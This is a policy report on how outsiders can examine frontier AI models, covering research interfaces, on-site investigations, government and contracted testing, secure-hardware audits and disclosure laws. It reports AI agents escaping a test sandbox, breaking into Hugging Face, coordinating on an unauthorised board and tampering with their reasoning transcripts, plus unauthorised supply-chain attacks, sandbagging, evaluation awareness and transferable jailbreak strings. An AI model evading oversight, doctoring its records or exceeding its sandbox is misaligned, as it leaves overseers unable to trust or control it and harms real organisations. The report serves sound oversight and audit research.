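The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, publishes both the weights and the training data of its OLMo models, and offers a tool that finds passages in the data that match a model's output word for word. A match doesn't prove that the model's ability came from that passage. To show that, researchers would have to retrain the model without the passage, which almost nobody outside AI companies could afford at frontier scale. Publishing the weights alone would help very little with this kind of study.

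### Repeating an experiment on a withdrawn model

Scientists need the same model to repeat an experiment and check its result, but a closed model can change within months. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% in its March version to 51% in its June version. They could compare the versions because OpenAI was still offering both.

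That March, OpenAI had given three days' notice that it would shut off Codex, its model for writing code. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan pointed out that about a hundred papers had used it. After complaints, OpenAI kept Codex available to researchers through a special programme, so others could check those papers only as long as the company chose to give them access.

Dated versions of a model don't guarantee that researchers can repeat a study on the same model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that evaluators can't easily verify whether a developer has changed a model, for instance by rounding its weights to save money. If researchers can download the weights, they can check the file's cryptographic fingerprint to confirm that they have the model used in the original study.

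Developers could reduce this problem without publishing anything. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It could then rerun an old model if someone questioned a result, but outsiders would still have to ask Anthropic to do it.

### Open-weight models as substitutes

Most of what outsiders know about the insides of language models comes from open-weight ones. Both hidden-behaviour contests above used them. Researchers have also used them to learn how to attack closed models. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used the weights of open models to compute strings of apparent gibberish that made those models answer harmful requests, then tried the same strings on closed models. The strings worked on GPT-4 for nearly half of the requests but on Claude 2 for only about 2%. The researchers suspected that the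 attack carried over to OpenAI's models partly because one of the open models was trained on ChatGPT's outputs.

Open-weight models are also close to the frontier in ability. *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from the research organisation Epoch AI, puts their lag behind the frontier at about three months in October 2025. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January on an index of overall ability. That gap was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag in cyberattack skills was six to seven months in October 2025.

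In practice, researchers work much further behind than that. Kimi K3 needs at least 64 accelerator chips, which few universities can spare for one experiment, so academics tend to study small or old models. For example, the lie-detector study used Gemma 2 9B, which Google had released more than two years earlier, in June 2024.

Findings also vary from one model to the next. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) tested whether 11 models could tell a test from ordinary use. A model with one billion weights gave the clearest internal signal, with a probe score of 0.873, but its own answers were right only 50.8% of the time, close to guessing. In Google's Gemma family, a model with two billion weights answered correctly 77% of the time, and one with 27 billion only 50.7%. Someone who had studied only one or two of these models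 could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about the rest, and even more easily about a closed model hundreds of times larger.

How well a substitute works therefore depends on the claim. Open-weight models are good for developing methods and for showing that a kind of failure is possible, but they can't show whether Claude or GPT has that failure. The failure may come from something particular to one model's training, and even two models with the same score on Epoch's index can have quite different faults.

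### Models that only the developer uses

Epoch's four-month lag covers only released models. Outsiders can't measure how far they are behind the models that companies keep to themselves, and they usually have neither black-box nor white-box access to those models.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that a public release produces evidence the company doesn't control, such as user complaints, researchers' tests, and comparisons by journalists and competitors. A model that only staff use produces none of this, so governments and the public can't reliably find out what it can do, what the company uses it for, or whether the company follows its own safety rules.

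The internal version may also be riskier than the one customers eventually get. Kwon and Casper say that companies often use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, for their own research. An internal system may be able to change code and start training runs. Staff can also keep adjusting it without naming each version, so a later study of the released model might not describe the one used internally. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) notes that it is unclear whether companies assess models for internal use the way they assess those they release.

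Models that a company uses only internally still affect the public. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described Claude as "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude", so a fault in an internal model could influence products that outsiders can test. The draft SL5 standard, written mainly for models used internally, would make such models even harder for outsiders to access. The public would learn more if even one independent tester could query such a model than if the company published the weights of last year's product.

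### How much testing really needs the weights

Some practitioners think the complaint is exaggerated. *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), by mathbabe, an auditor who tests companies' algorithms from the outside, appeared within weeks of Casper and colleagues' paper and called it the odd product of academics writing about work done mostly outside universities. Google had similarly told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated, and Google had an obvious interest in making it.

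*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Auditors can repeat queries easily, use the same methods on any kind of model, and see how the system would behave in practice, with less risk than deeper access. Seeing the system in practice matters because a product includes filters that aren't in the weights. An auditor who studied only the weights of Anthropic's Fable 5 would learn little about the classifiers that set it apart from Mythos 5.

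This reply is mostly right for harms that ordinary users run into, such as bad advice, biased answers or copied pictures. It is much weaker when a company wants to show that something is absent. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that companies increasingly use outside evaluations to show governments and others that a model is safe enough to release. Companies often give the evaluators limited access, however, which makes the results less rigorous. In the sandbagging contest, competent testers recommended the wrong model after four person-weeks of work, which shows how such an evaluation could go wrong.

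The other common objection is that nobody can recall weights once a developer publishes them. Recent evidence makes this objection more serious. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had produced working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. The model developed them from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

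This is a strong argument against publishing the weights of the most capable models for the sake of science. It is a weak argument against the proposal from Casper and colleagues, who wanted auditors to examine models that stay on the developer's machines. In practice the dispute is over who decides what outsiders can examine. *Frontier AI Auditing* finds that their access still depends on the developer's discretion, and that access to internals, source code and training data is highly limited. A company can therefore cite the danger of releasing weights when it has refused something much smaller, such as output probabilities or the ability to write the start of a reply.

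### Terms of service and a safe harbour

Even black-box research needs the company's permission. Midjourney banned Southen after he reported his first results, and banned him again when he opened a new account.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) describes common obstacles to outside research. Companies' terms let them close a researcher's account without giving a reason or allowing an appeal, and sometimes take legal action. Enforcement is often lax, but researchers can't tell in advance which tests will get them into trouble, so some don't run them. Existing safe harbours protect people who look for security flaws, but not those doing other good-faith research, such as studies of bias or copyright.

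For SL3, RAND advises companies to block jailbreak attempts, questions about dangerous content and unusual numbers of queries, and to suspend the account in severe cases. An independent safety test could easily involve all three, so this advice adds to the limits on outside research.

The paper proposes that companies promise not to sue people who test models in good faith and report what they find responsibly, and not to suspend their accounts. Universities or other independent bodies would help decide who qualifies for the account protection, so that a company couldn't limit it to researchers it favors. These promises would place little burden on a developer and expose none of its weights. The law offers researchers less help. In October 2024 the Library of Congress declined to exempt research on generative AI from the US ban on breaking digital locks, largely because the researchers' difficulties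 came from companies' control over accounts rather than from the ban.

A drawback of registering researchers is that the developer learns which accounts are theirs. It could then exempt those accounts from the altered answers that American agencies have recommended as a defence against distillation, or give them a more cautious version of the model than other users get. Researchers would need some anonymous accounts to check for this, and a safe harbour that covers only registered accounts would not protect that work.

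## Ways to examine a model without taking its weights

A researcher can study a model's activations without a copy of the model if the developer runs the experiment on its own machines and sends back the results. Toby Shevlane, a researcher in AI governance, set out the general idea in *Structured Access* (2022). He pointed out that a model is also a tool, which people can use without having a copy, whereas debates about publishing AI research had mostly treated models as information to share or withhold. The developer has to restrict what people do with the tool, and stop them from getting around the restrictions by modifying or reverse engineering it. Both are much easier if the model stays on the developer's servers.

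Shevlane was mainly concerned with safe use, which the commercial APIs of the time already partly provided. Scientists need more from an interface than customers do. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the British defence think tank RUSI, draws on a 2023 taxonomy by Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager. The taxonomy separates sampling a model's outputs from inspecting, fine-tuning and modifying the model. Bucknall and Trager found "little clarity" about which functions would help researchers most.

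Outsiders can now examine a closed model, or could in principle, under five kinds of arrangement. The terms vary from case to case, but these are typical:

| Arrangement | Who gets in | What they can run | What leaves | Who controls publication | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research interface | Approved account holders | Experiments on the model's internals | Results, up to a quota | The researcher, within the terms of use | Weights, pieced together from many results |
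| Work on the premises | A few named visitors | Whatever the developer makes available | A report | The visitors, after a check for secrets | Whatever the visitors remember |
| Government institute | Government staff | Tests of behaviour, often with safeguards off | Transcripts and scores | The institute, within its agreement | Dangerous outputs and login details |
| Contracted evaluator | A firm the developer chooses | Whatever the contract allows | Scores and a report | Depends on the contract | The same, plus secrets of the firm's other clients |
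| Secure hardware | Nobody, only code | A program both sides have approved | A result in a fixed format | Both sides, in advance | Whatever a flaw in the chip or program exposes |

### Sending the experiment to the model

The most developed research interface, the National Deep Inference Fabric, serves open-weight models. The project is based at Northeastern University and funded by the US National Science Foundation, and it runs large models for researchers who lack the hardware. A researcher writes an experiment on a laptop. The experiment might run some sentences through the model, set one activation to zero and save the output of a later layer. The software sends these instructions to the server, which carries them out and returns only the values the researcher asked to save.

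A developer could build the same thing for a closed model, but it would have to control what researchers save. Open-weight models don't need that control because anyone can already download the weights. No frontier developer is publicly known to offer outside scientists this kind of access to its closed flagship model.

A researcher might want to know whether a model internally distinguishes a test from ordinary use. If the researcher runs a million tokens through the model and records the activations from a layer 8,192 numbers wide, at two bytes per number, the data comes to 8,192 × 1,000,000 × 2 bytes, or about 16.4 gigabytes. Under RAND's example quota of one gigabyte a month, copying it off the server would take more than 16 months. A hundred such layers would produce 1.6 terabytes, slightly more than the published weights of Kimi K3.

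The researcher could instead send a program into the secure system to train a probe on the activations there. The probe needs one weight for each of the 8,192 activation values, plus a bias, which takes about 16 kilobytes. A table of its accuracy takes less than one kilobyte. The monthly quota would cover about 60,000 probes.

A study is still possible after this change if the researcher can specify the calculation in advance. The lie-detector experiment would still work because its result was a score for each detector. Retraining a model to find out whether it had been hiding an ability would also work, since only the scores from before and after retraining have to leave the secure system. Even the method of Haselhorst and colleagues, which trains a public model to copy a suspect model's activations, could work if the researcher brought the public model into the system and left the trained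 copy there.

Exploratory work suffers most, because a scientist looking through raw activations may notice a strange pattern that no planned summary would have included. Some researchers also train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break activations into features that people can interpret. For this layer, an autoencoder with 65,536 features would contain over a billion numbers and take up about 2.1 gigabytes, more than two months' quota. It could stay inside the system, but then other laboratories couldn't reuse it.

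Checking someone else's work also gets harder. If a second scientist suspects a bug in the program that trained the probe, the 16-kilobyte result isn't enough to check for it. The developer would have to keep the program, the text and that exact version of the model, and let the second scientist rerun the experiment. It could also release a random sample of the activations for debugging, which would take up only 164 megabytes for 10,000 of the million tokens.

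Outputs that stay within a size cap can still reveal weights. Many steps inside a network multiply a list of activations x by a matrix of weights W to give y = Wx. Someone who obtains x and y for 8,192 sufficiently varied tokens can solve for an 8,192-by-8,192 matrix W, apart from rounding errors. That takes about 268 megabytes of activations, well within a month's quota. The developer therefore has to consider which points in the network an interface exposes as well as how much data it returns. The researcher's original 16 gigabytes would have been safer in this respect, because they all came from one point.

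### Six days at OpenAI

Visitors to a company's offices can read records that are not available through any interface. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped the isolated environment where they were taking a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI let two people from METR and a contractor from Redwood Research investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack that lasted several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board.

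Henry (2026) reports in a blog post, *Unread, Not Unreadable*, that the investigators spent six days on site, worked from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning and published 91 pages. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either.

The transcripts were also imperfect evidence, because the agents believed a scorer would read them and had researched how to edit or delete them. METR found successful tampering in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The tampering it found was small in scale, but METR couldn't rule out that it had missed better attempts.

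Henry argues that someone should have examined the model's activations, since the agents could edit what they wrote. This is reasonable, although Henry also cites Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours". Nobody knows whether the activations would have explained the hack. Without a working copy of the model, the investigators couldn't check, and they couldn't rerun the events to test their explanation. A developer could keep both possible after a serious incident by preserving the weights and the software around them, which would cost very little compared with the investigation.

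Access to the premises is therefore a poor measure of what an examiner can learn. These three people saw far more of OpenAI's internal records than a customer could, but a customer can at least query the model.

### What the UK institute could and couldn't see

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for the British government. Hurel and colleagues report that it assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts its government backing at £360 million, while its American counterpart was due to receive about $10 million for the year. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Claude Mythos for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Anthropic decided whether to grant this access, and AISI's funding and expertise help explain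 why it did.

On 1 December 2026, AISI published tests of two OpenAI models on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke in on every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The network had no deliberately planted way in. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and the fastest attempt took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. No security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

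In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off. The abstract doesn't mention access to weights or activations, and the tests didn't need it, since AISI gave the models a task and recorded what they did. This is black-box access with the filters removed, which is very useful because an ordinary customer trying the same thing would mostly have measured the filters.

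The lack of internal access hardly matters for the two models that broke into the network, because their success proves they are capable of it. It matters more for GPT-5.6 Sol, because AISI would have needed to retrain the model to check properly for sandbagging, though there is no sign that it held back.

OpenAI has sometimes given AISI more access. In September 2025, the company said it had let AISI's testers use unreleased versions of its safeguards, use models with some guardrails removed, and read the reasoning of its safety monitors. This was much less than giving them the weights, but it suited their purpose of finding ways around the safeguards.

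AISI's own test systems have proved dangerous. In one exercise, it ran seven models 122 times to compare two simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, to match what a human attacker could do, and had switched off the developers' filters. The agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In October 2026, AISI published a study of why one of them, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on. By then AISI had tightened the security of its tests and said it had more to do. The incident isn't known to have exposed anyone's weights, but it shows that a developer needs to ask how well an examiner can both keep secrets and contain a model.

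### Audits that run inside a chip

Secure hardware could let an examiner test a model that neither side wants to show the other in full. Suppose an institute has secret questions about biological weapons. It doesn't want the developer to see them, because the developer could train the model to pass, and the developer doesn't want the institute to have the weights. The two sides could proceed as follows:

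1. The institute writes an audit program, both sides inspect it, and they agree that it may output only one score for each group of questions.
2. The developer supplies the encrypted weights and the institute supplies the encrypted questions.
3. A chip that supports confidential computing checks that it has the approved program, decrypts the weights and questions in protected memory and runs the test.
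4. The chip releases the scores with a digital signature that covers fingerprints of the program, the weights and the questions.
5. The institute checks the signature, which proves which program ran on which files.

The signature doesn't prove that the weights belong to the model customers use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests comparing the weights and code used in the evaluation with those used in deployment or training. The developer's ordinary servers would therefore need to produce signed fingerprints too. Otherwise, the developer could easily pass an audit of a few machines by running a specially prepared model on them.

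In an audit, the developer may both operate the machine and have a reason to cheat, which makes the chip's lack of protection against physical attacks more serious. Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips were secure enough against well-resourced states. Housing the machine in a neutral data centre or having inspectors watch it would help, but would be less convenient.

Trials so far have used models that nobody needed to protect. In 2025, Christoph Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype that ran standard safety tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 inside secure hardware. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried the approach with Anthropic and AISI, using a small public model. These trials show that the steps can work together, but they provide little evidence that the method would work on a model spread over dozens of chips, or that a developer would let a regulator rely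 on it.

The format also limits what an auditor can learn. An approved program with a fixed output works well for repeating a known test on each new model, but poorly for an investigation like the one at OpenAI, where investigators based each new question on what they had just found. The two sides would have to approve a new program each time the questions changed.

### Anthropic's outside reviewers

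Since version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has provided for outside review of the company's reasoning about a model. Anthropic sends reviewers its Risk Report with no redactions beyond those it needs to obey the law or protect its legal rights, and asks them to publish a critique within 30 days. The critique covers whether the report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, where the reviewers disagree, how Anthropic could reduce the risk, and whether its public redactions are justified.

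Reviewers can't publish confidential details such as the model's architecture, cost or size, but they may write anything else, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. This is a good rule because reviewers who have seen the redacted evidence can at least tell readers whether it matters.

The policy requires a review only when two conditions hold: the report covers a model that could, by Anthropic's measure, compress two years of AI progress into one, and the public version leaves out so much that an outside safety researcher couldn't judge the conclusions. In February 2026 Anthropic said that its models didn't yet require a review but that it was already running pilots. Since version 3.2, in April, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to ask for one. The Trust appoints some of Anthropic's directors, and its members have no financial stake in the company.

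METR completed an early review of this kind in October 2025. It examined Anthropic's pilot report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 would act against people's wishes in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe, which Anthropic had judged very low but not negligible. METR agreed with that overall judgement but disputed parts of the argument for it. Its agreement is some evidence for the judgement, since METR had looked for weaknesses and published those it found. But the review came too late to affect the release of Opus 4, which had been on sale since May.

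The current policy has a similar weakness. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve a Risk Report before it goes to the board, and reviewers receive it within a week of that approval. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board's own review, and may later require this. Even then, reviewers would have no veto, and they would be examining a document, with no promise of access to the model. They might notice a bad argument, but they would probably miss a test that Anthropic had run incorrectly and described in good faith.

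### Who picks, pays and can block

An examiner who depends on the developer for money or future access has an incentive to be lenient. Under Anthropic's policy, reviewing organisations can't have a financial interest in the company, and their staff on the review can't have close personal relationships there. Reviewers also shouldn't be teams whose income and reputation depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them. Anthropic still chooses the reviewers, but it now lets the Trust approve or reject its choice.

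Commercial evaluators would find some of those conditions hard to meet. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports tests that Irregular, a security company, carried out with OpenAI. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but neither solved any in the hardest group. In the report, Irregular thanks OpenAI for its commitment to testing and security. Gekker and colleagues, three of whom work at Irregular, recommend better auditing protocols. Irregular could profit from these because it sells tests and audits to frontier developers and governments.

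The result could still be correct. AISI, which is funded by taxpayers, also found a sharp rise in hacking ability between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and agreement between examiners with different funders is better evidence than either could provide alone. However, a high score on a hacking test can promote a model as well as warn about it, so a firm's willingness to publish one is little evidence that it would publish something that embarrassed its client.

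METR doesn't charge developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. AISI doesn't need developers' money but depends on their cooperation, because it can't compel a company to hand over a model. The British government has also signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI about using their technology, so its interests go beyond testing. AISI still publishes unwelcome findings. In September 2026, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

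The power to block publication may matter more than money. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI gave it more information than usual, including access to the model's reasoning. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's account. METR disclosed this condition and said it hadn't accepted one like it for any other report on its website. Anthropic's terms for METR's assessment in October 2026 were better because METR could publish its main conclusions freely, even though Anthropic redacted much of the evidence.

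A developer needs some chance to remove real secrets, such as a training method or a security flaw it hasn't fixed, but its communications staff don't need to approve the conclusions. A contract could give the company a fixed period to identify specific secrets, require the examiner to state how much the company had removed, and let the examiner publish the rest even if the company objected.

### Grading the audit as well as the model

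Phrases such as "independently tested" can mean anything from a week of queries to months inside a company. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish these cases. AAL-1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems. AAL-4, the highest level, involves continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them.

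These levels describe how much confidence an audit can justify. They differ from Hurel and colleagues' access levels AL1 to AL3, which correspond to black-box, grey-box and white-box access, with more documentation at each level.

More access usually permits a better audit, but it doesn't guarantee one. A two-day audit with full access to the weights might justify less confidence than one based on three months of querying the model.

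Neither scale would fully describe the cases above. At OpenAI, METR had extensive internal records but no access to the model. AISI had a model without its filters but, as far as its published results show, no access to its internals. A single grade would hide these differences, so an audit report should also state what the examiners asked for and didn't get. A grade would still help an insurer or government department decide whether to rely on an audit, and it would make it harder for a company to present a week of queries as a full inspection.

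### Examiners as insiders

Anyone a developer admits becomes an insider. Hurel and colleagues, whose report Google funded, held three workshops and consulted 39 experts on the risks, some of them from frontier laboratories. Their list has seven categories:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its abilities
- manipulation of the model
- bypassing its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- compromised login details
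- access that persists

Only the first necessarily involves the weights. An evaluator who never sees them could still lose a password for an unfiltered model or keep an account that somebody forgot to close.

The added risk of theft need not be large. At the invented rate used earlier, a one-in-a-thousand chance of theft per person each year, adding ten examiners to 100 employees with access would raise the yearly chance of a theft from about 9.5% to 10.4%. Most examiners need much less access than those employees have. A developer that lets dozens of its own engineers near the weights can't easily argue that two visitors on a supervised computer would be too risky.

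Putting a copy on the examiner's own machines creates another place from which the weights can leak or be stolen. LLaMA and the Mistral model both leaked after their developers gave copies to outsiders, and an evaluation firm holding the weights of several competing companies would be an attractive target for spies. All five arrangements in the table avoid this risk if the model stays with the developer or in hardware that neither side can open.

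Hurel and colleagues recommend familiar precautions, such as giving evaluators only the access they need and ending it on a fixed date, and they divide responsibility for these between the developer and the evaluator. The division matters because only the evaluator can secure its laptops, and only the developer can revoke old passwords. A university group may be unable to afford the secure offices and vetted staff that a developer demands, which would leave the work to governments and companies like Irregular. The developer could give that group access with far fewer conditions through an interface that returns only a 16-kilobyte probe, because the group would have much less data to lose.

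## Disclosure laws and their exceptions for trade secrets

METR, AISI and Anthropic's reviewers all need a developer's consent to get access. Disclosure laws remove some of that choice. California and the European Union already require frontier developers to publish certain information and give officials more in confidence, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. The laws differ in what a company may hold back and in whether anyone checks its reasons.

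| Rule | What the public gets | What officials get | What a company may withhold | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model | Incident reports, and summaries of risks from internal use | Trade secrets and security details, from published documents | Nobody in advance; the attorney general can sue |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same | The same, plus details of ownership | The same | Nobody in advance; the attorney general can sue, and a new state office can make rules |
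| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | A summary of training data, and sometimes summaries of safety documents | Technical documentation, safety documents and, on demand, access to the model | Trade secrets and security details from the public, but very little from officials | The AI Office, which can see the fuller version |
| California's AB 2013 | A summary of training data | Nothing extra | The statute has no exception for trade secrets | The attorney general, probably through consumer law |

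### California's black bars

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) puts its main duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. These companies must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including how they protect unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties", so they must disclose something about their defences against their own staff. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their risk assessments, the results and how far outside evaluators took part.

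SB 53 lets the company redact whatever it must to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years, but it doesn't have to show that text to anyone. Suppose a company removes the number of employees who can access its weights and says it withheld staffing figures for security reasons. Officials see the same redacted version as the public, so they can't tell whether the number is 40 or 4,000. The attorney general could presumably obtain the full text in an investigation, but would first need some reason to suspect the redaction.

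Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company large enough to face the penalty. Violations include misleading statements about catastrophic risk and failure to follow the company's own framework. Because companies can be penalized for breaking their own frameworks, they have a reason to promise little in them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) notes that it remains legally unclear what would count as breaking a framework. Most of the twelve frameworks it graded used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions like pausing development. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic moved its most demanding language into recommendations, as a cautious lawyer would have advised. Anthropic gave other reasons for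 the change, and nothing public suggests that the law was one of them.

SB 53's compute threshold leaves a gap that matters particularly for weights. Developers must report on a new model only if it used more than 10²⁶ operations, and Kaplan disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer. Anthropic publishes safety reports anyway, but California may not have required them for most of those models. Outsiders can't easily tell which models the law covers, because companies treat training compute as a secret. By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, and it must consider whether people other than the developer could verify them.

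The other gap is in the definition of a "critical safety incident", which a developer must report to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Theft of a frontier model's weights counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a spy copied an unreleased model, the developer would have no duty under this provision to tell anyone until the theft had led to death or injury. That is far too late, because stolen weights cannot be recalled. SB 53 will also probably do little to improve the already thin public record of thefts.

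Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary, but it may include only anonymised and aggregated information and must omit anything that would compromise a trade secret.

### What New York adds

New York copied most of California's text, including its redaction rule and its narrow definition of weight theft. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March and that the act also gives rule-making powers to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

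New York State Senate's *A. 9449* differs mostly in ways that favour the regulator. A company must describe "in detail" how it handles each topic and report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. It must also register, name its major owners and pay a share of the regulating office's costs. A regulator with its own budget and staff is more likely to understand what companies submit than an emergency agency that also handles wildfires.

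New York opened its registration portal on 10 November. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) gives the maximum penalties as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

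New York's office may also pass confidential reports to other government bodies. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests doing this through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. Other officials might then notice a problem that New York had missed, but each additional recipient also increases the risk of a leak.

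### Europe gives officials more and the public less

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires AI companies to disclose different information to regulators, businesses and the public. A company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe must keep technical documentation and hand it to the AI Office on request. The documentation covers the architecture, the number of parameters and the computing power used in training, all of which OpenAI withheld from the public for GPT-4. Businesses that build products on the model get a shorter document, which doesn't have to reveal trade secrets. The public gets a summary of the training data.

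A developer can't refuse a request from the AI Office just by calling the information a trade secret. Article 78 requires officials to protect trade secrets, including source code. They must ask only for what is strictly necessary to assess a risk, secure what they receive, and delete it once they no longer need it.

Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model directly if documents aren't enough to judge whether a company is complying, or if the office is investigating a risk on a European scale. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and can demand access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article doesn't mention weights, but its wording would seem to cover a demand to run white-box experiments on the developer's own machines. A demand for a copy of the weights file would be hard to justify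 as strictly necessary.

If a company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum is $300 million. The Act set August 2026 as the date the Commission could begin enforcing these duties.

Developers of the most capable models can show that they comply by signing the Code of Practice, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The safety and security chapter requires companies to guard against insider threats, "including in the form of (self-)exfiltration or sabotage carried out ...", and lists background checks for people who could access unreleased weights. It also requires each company to give the AI Office a description of all the security measures it has put in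 place.

A signatory must therefore prevent most of its own staff from accessing its weights and explain to the AI Office in Brussels how it does so. These duties are compatible because the company can describe its controls without sharing the weights. But a complete description would help a thief, so the AI Office has to guard it nearly as carefully as the company does.

The Code treats theft more sensibly than the American laws do, because it requires a company to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the exfiltration of weights, within five days, even if nobody has been injured. However, signatories have to publish summaries of their safety documents only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. European officials may know much more about a model than Californian officials do, but the public could learn less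 from what the Code requires than from what California makes the same company publish.

### Models that only staff use

Public reports usually appear when a company releases a model, so they usually don't cover models it keeps internal. California and New York therefore require large developers to send officials confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. In California, a company can choose another reasonable schedule and inform the state, but in New York, the state must agree to it.

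Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, propose a single reporting format that would satisfy both states and the EU. They admit that European law is less clear on internal use. The Code requires a company to tell the AI Office how it uses a model, including to develop other models, but the AI Act doesn't specify whether its duties to assess and reduce risk extend to internal use.

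The quarterly default is slow compared with the pace of development. Anthropic staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, 42 days before the company announced the model on 7 April. A model's whole period of secret use could therefore fall between two quarterly summaries. Delaney and colleagues want a new report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, which would solve this problem.

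The reporting format covers two dangers: a model that misbehaves on its own, and an employee who misuses or steals one. For each, the company reports on means, motive and opportunity. For employees, the means are whatever the internal model can do that public ones can't, such as giving more help with a biological weapon. Evidence about motive includes how the company vets staff and how often they break security rules. Opportunity covers access controls, logging and the number of people at each level of access.

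Delaney and colleagues recommend putting the section on employees in a confidential annex because it could guide a malicious insider. A description of how the monitoring works does belong there, but a company could still publish rounded headcounts, such as the figure Greenblatt wanted from Anthropic.

OpenAI's accident in July shows how much the reporting rules leave to the company's judgement. Most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face were instances of an unreleased research model, as Narayan notes. The attack isn't known to have injured anyone, which rules out most of SB 53's definitions of a critical safety incident. One definition that could still apply covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". The agents had tampered with some of the transcripts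 of their reasoning, and the test was meant to measure hacking, not deception. But the developer must first decide whether the risk has materially increased, and if it decides not, officials may never receive a report that would let them question that decision.

### Training data and xAI's lawsuit

Lawmakers have required more public disclosure about training data than about any of the other four assets in this report's list. Both Europe and California require companies to publish a summary of the data they use.

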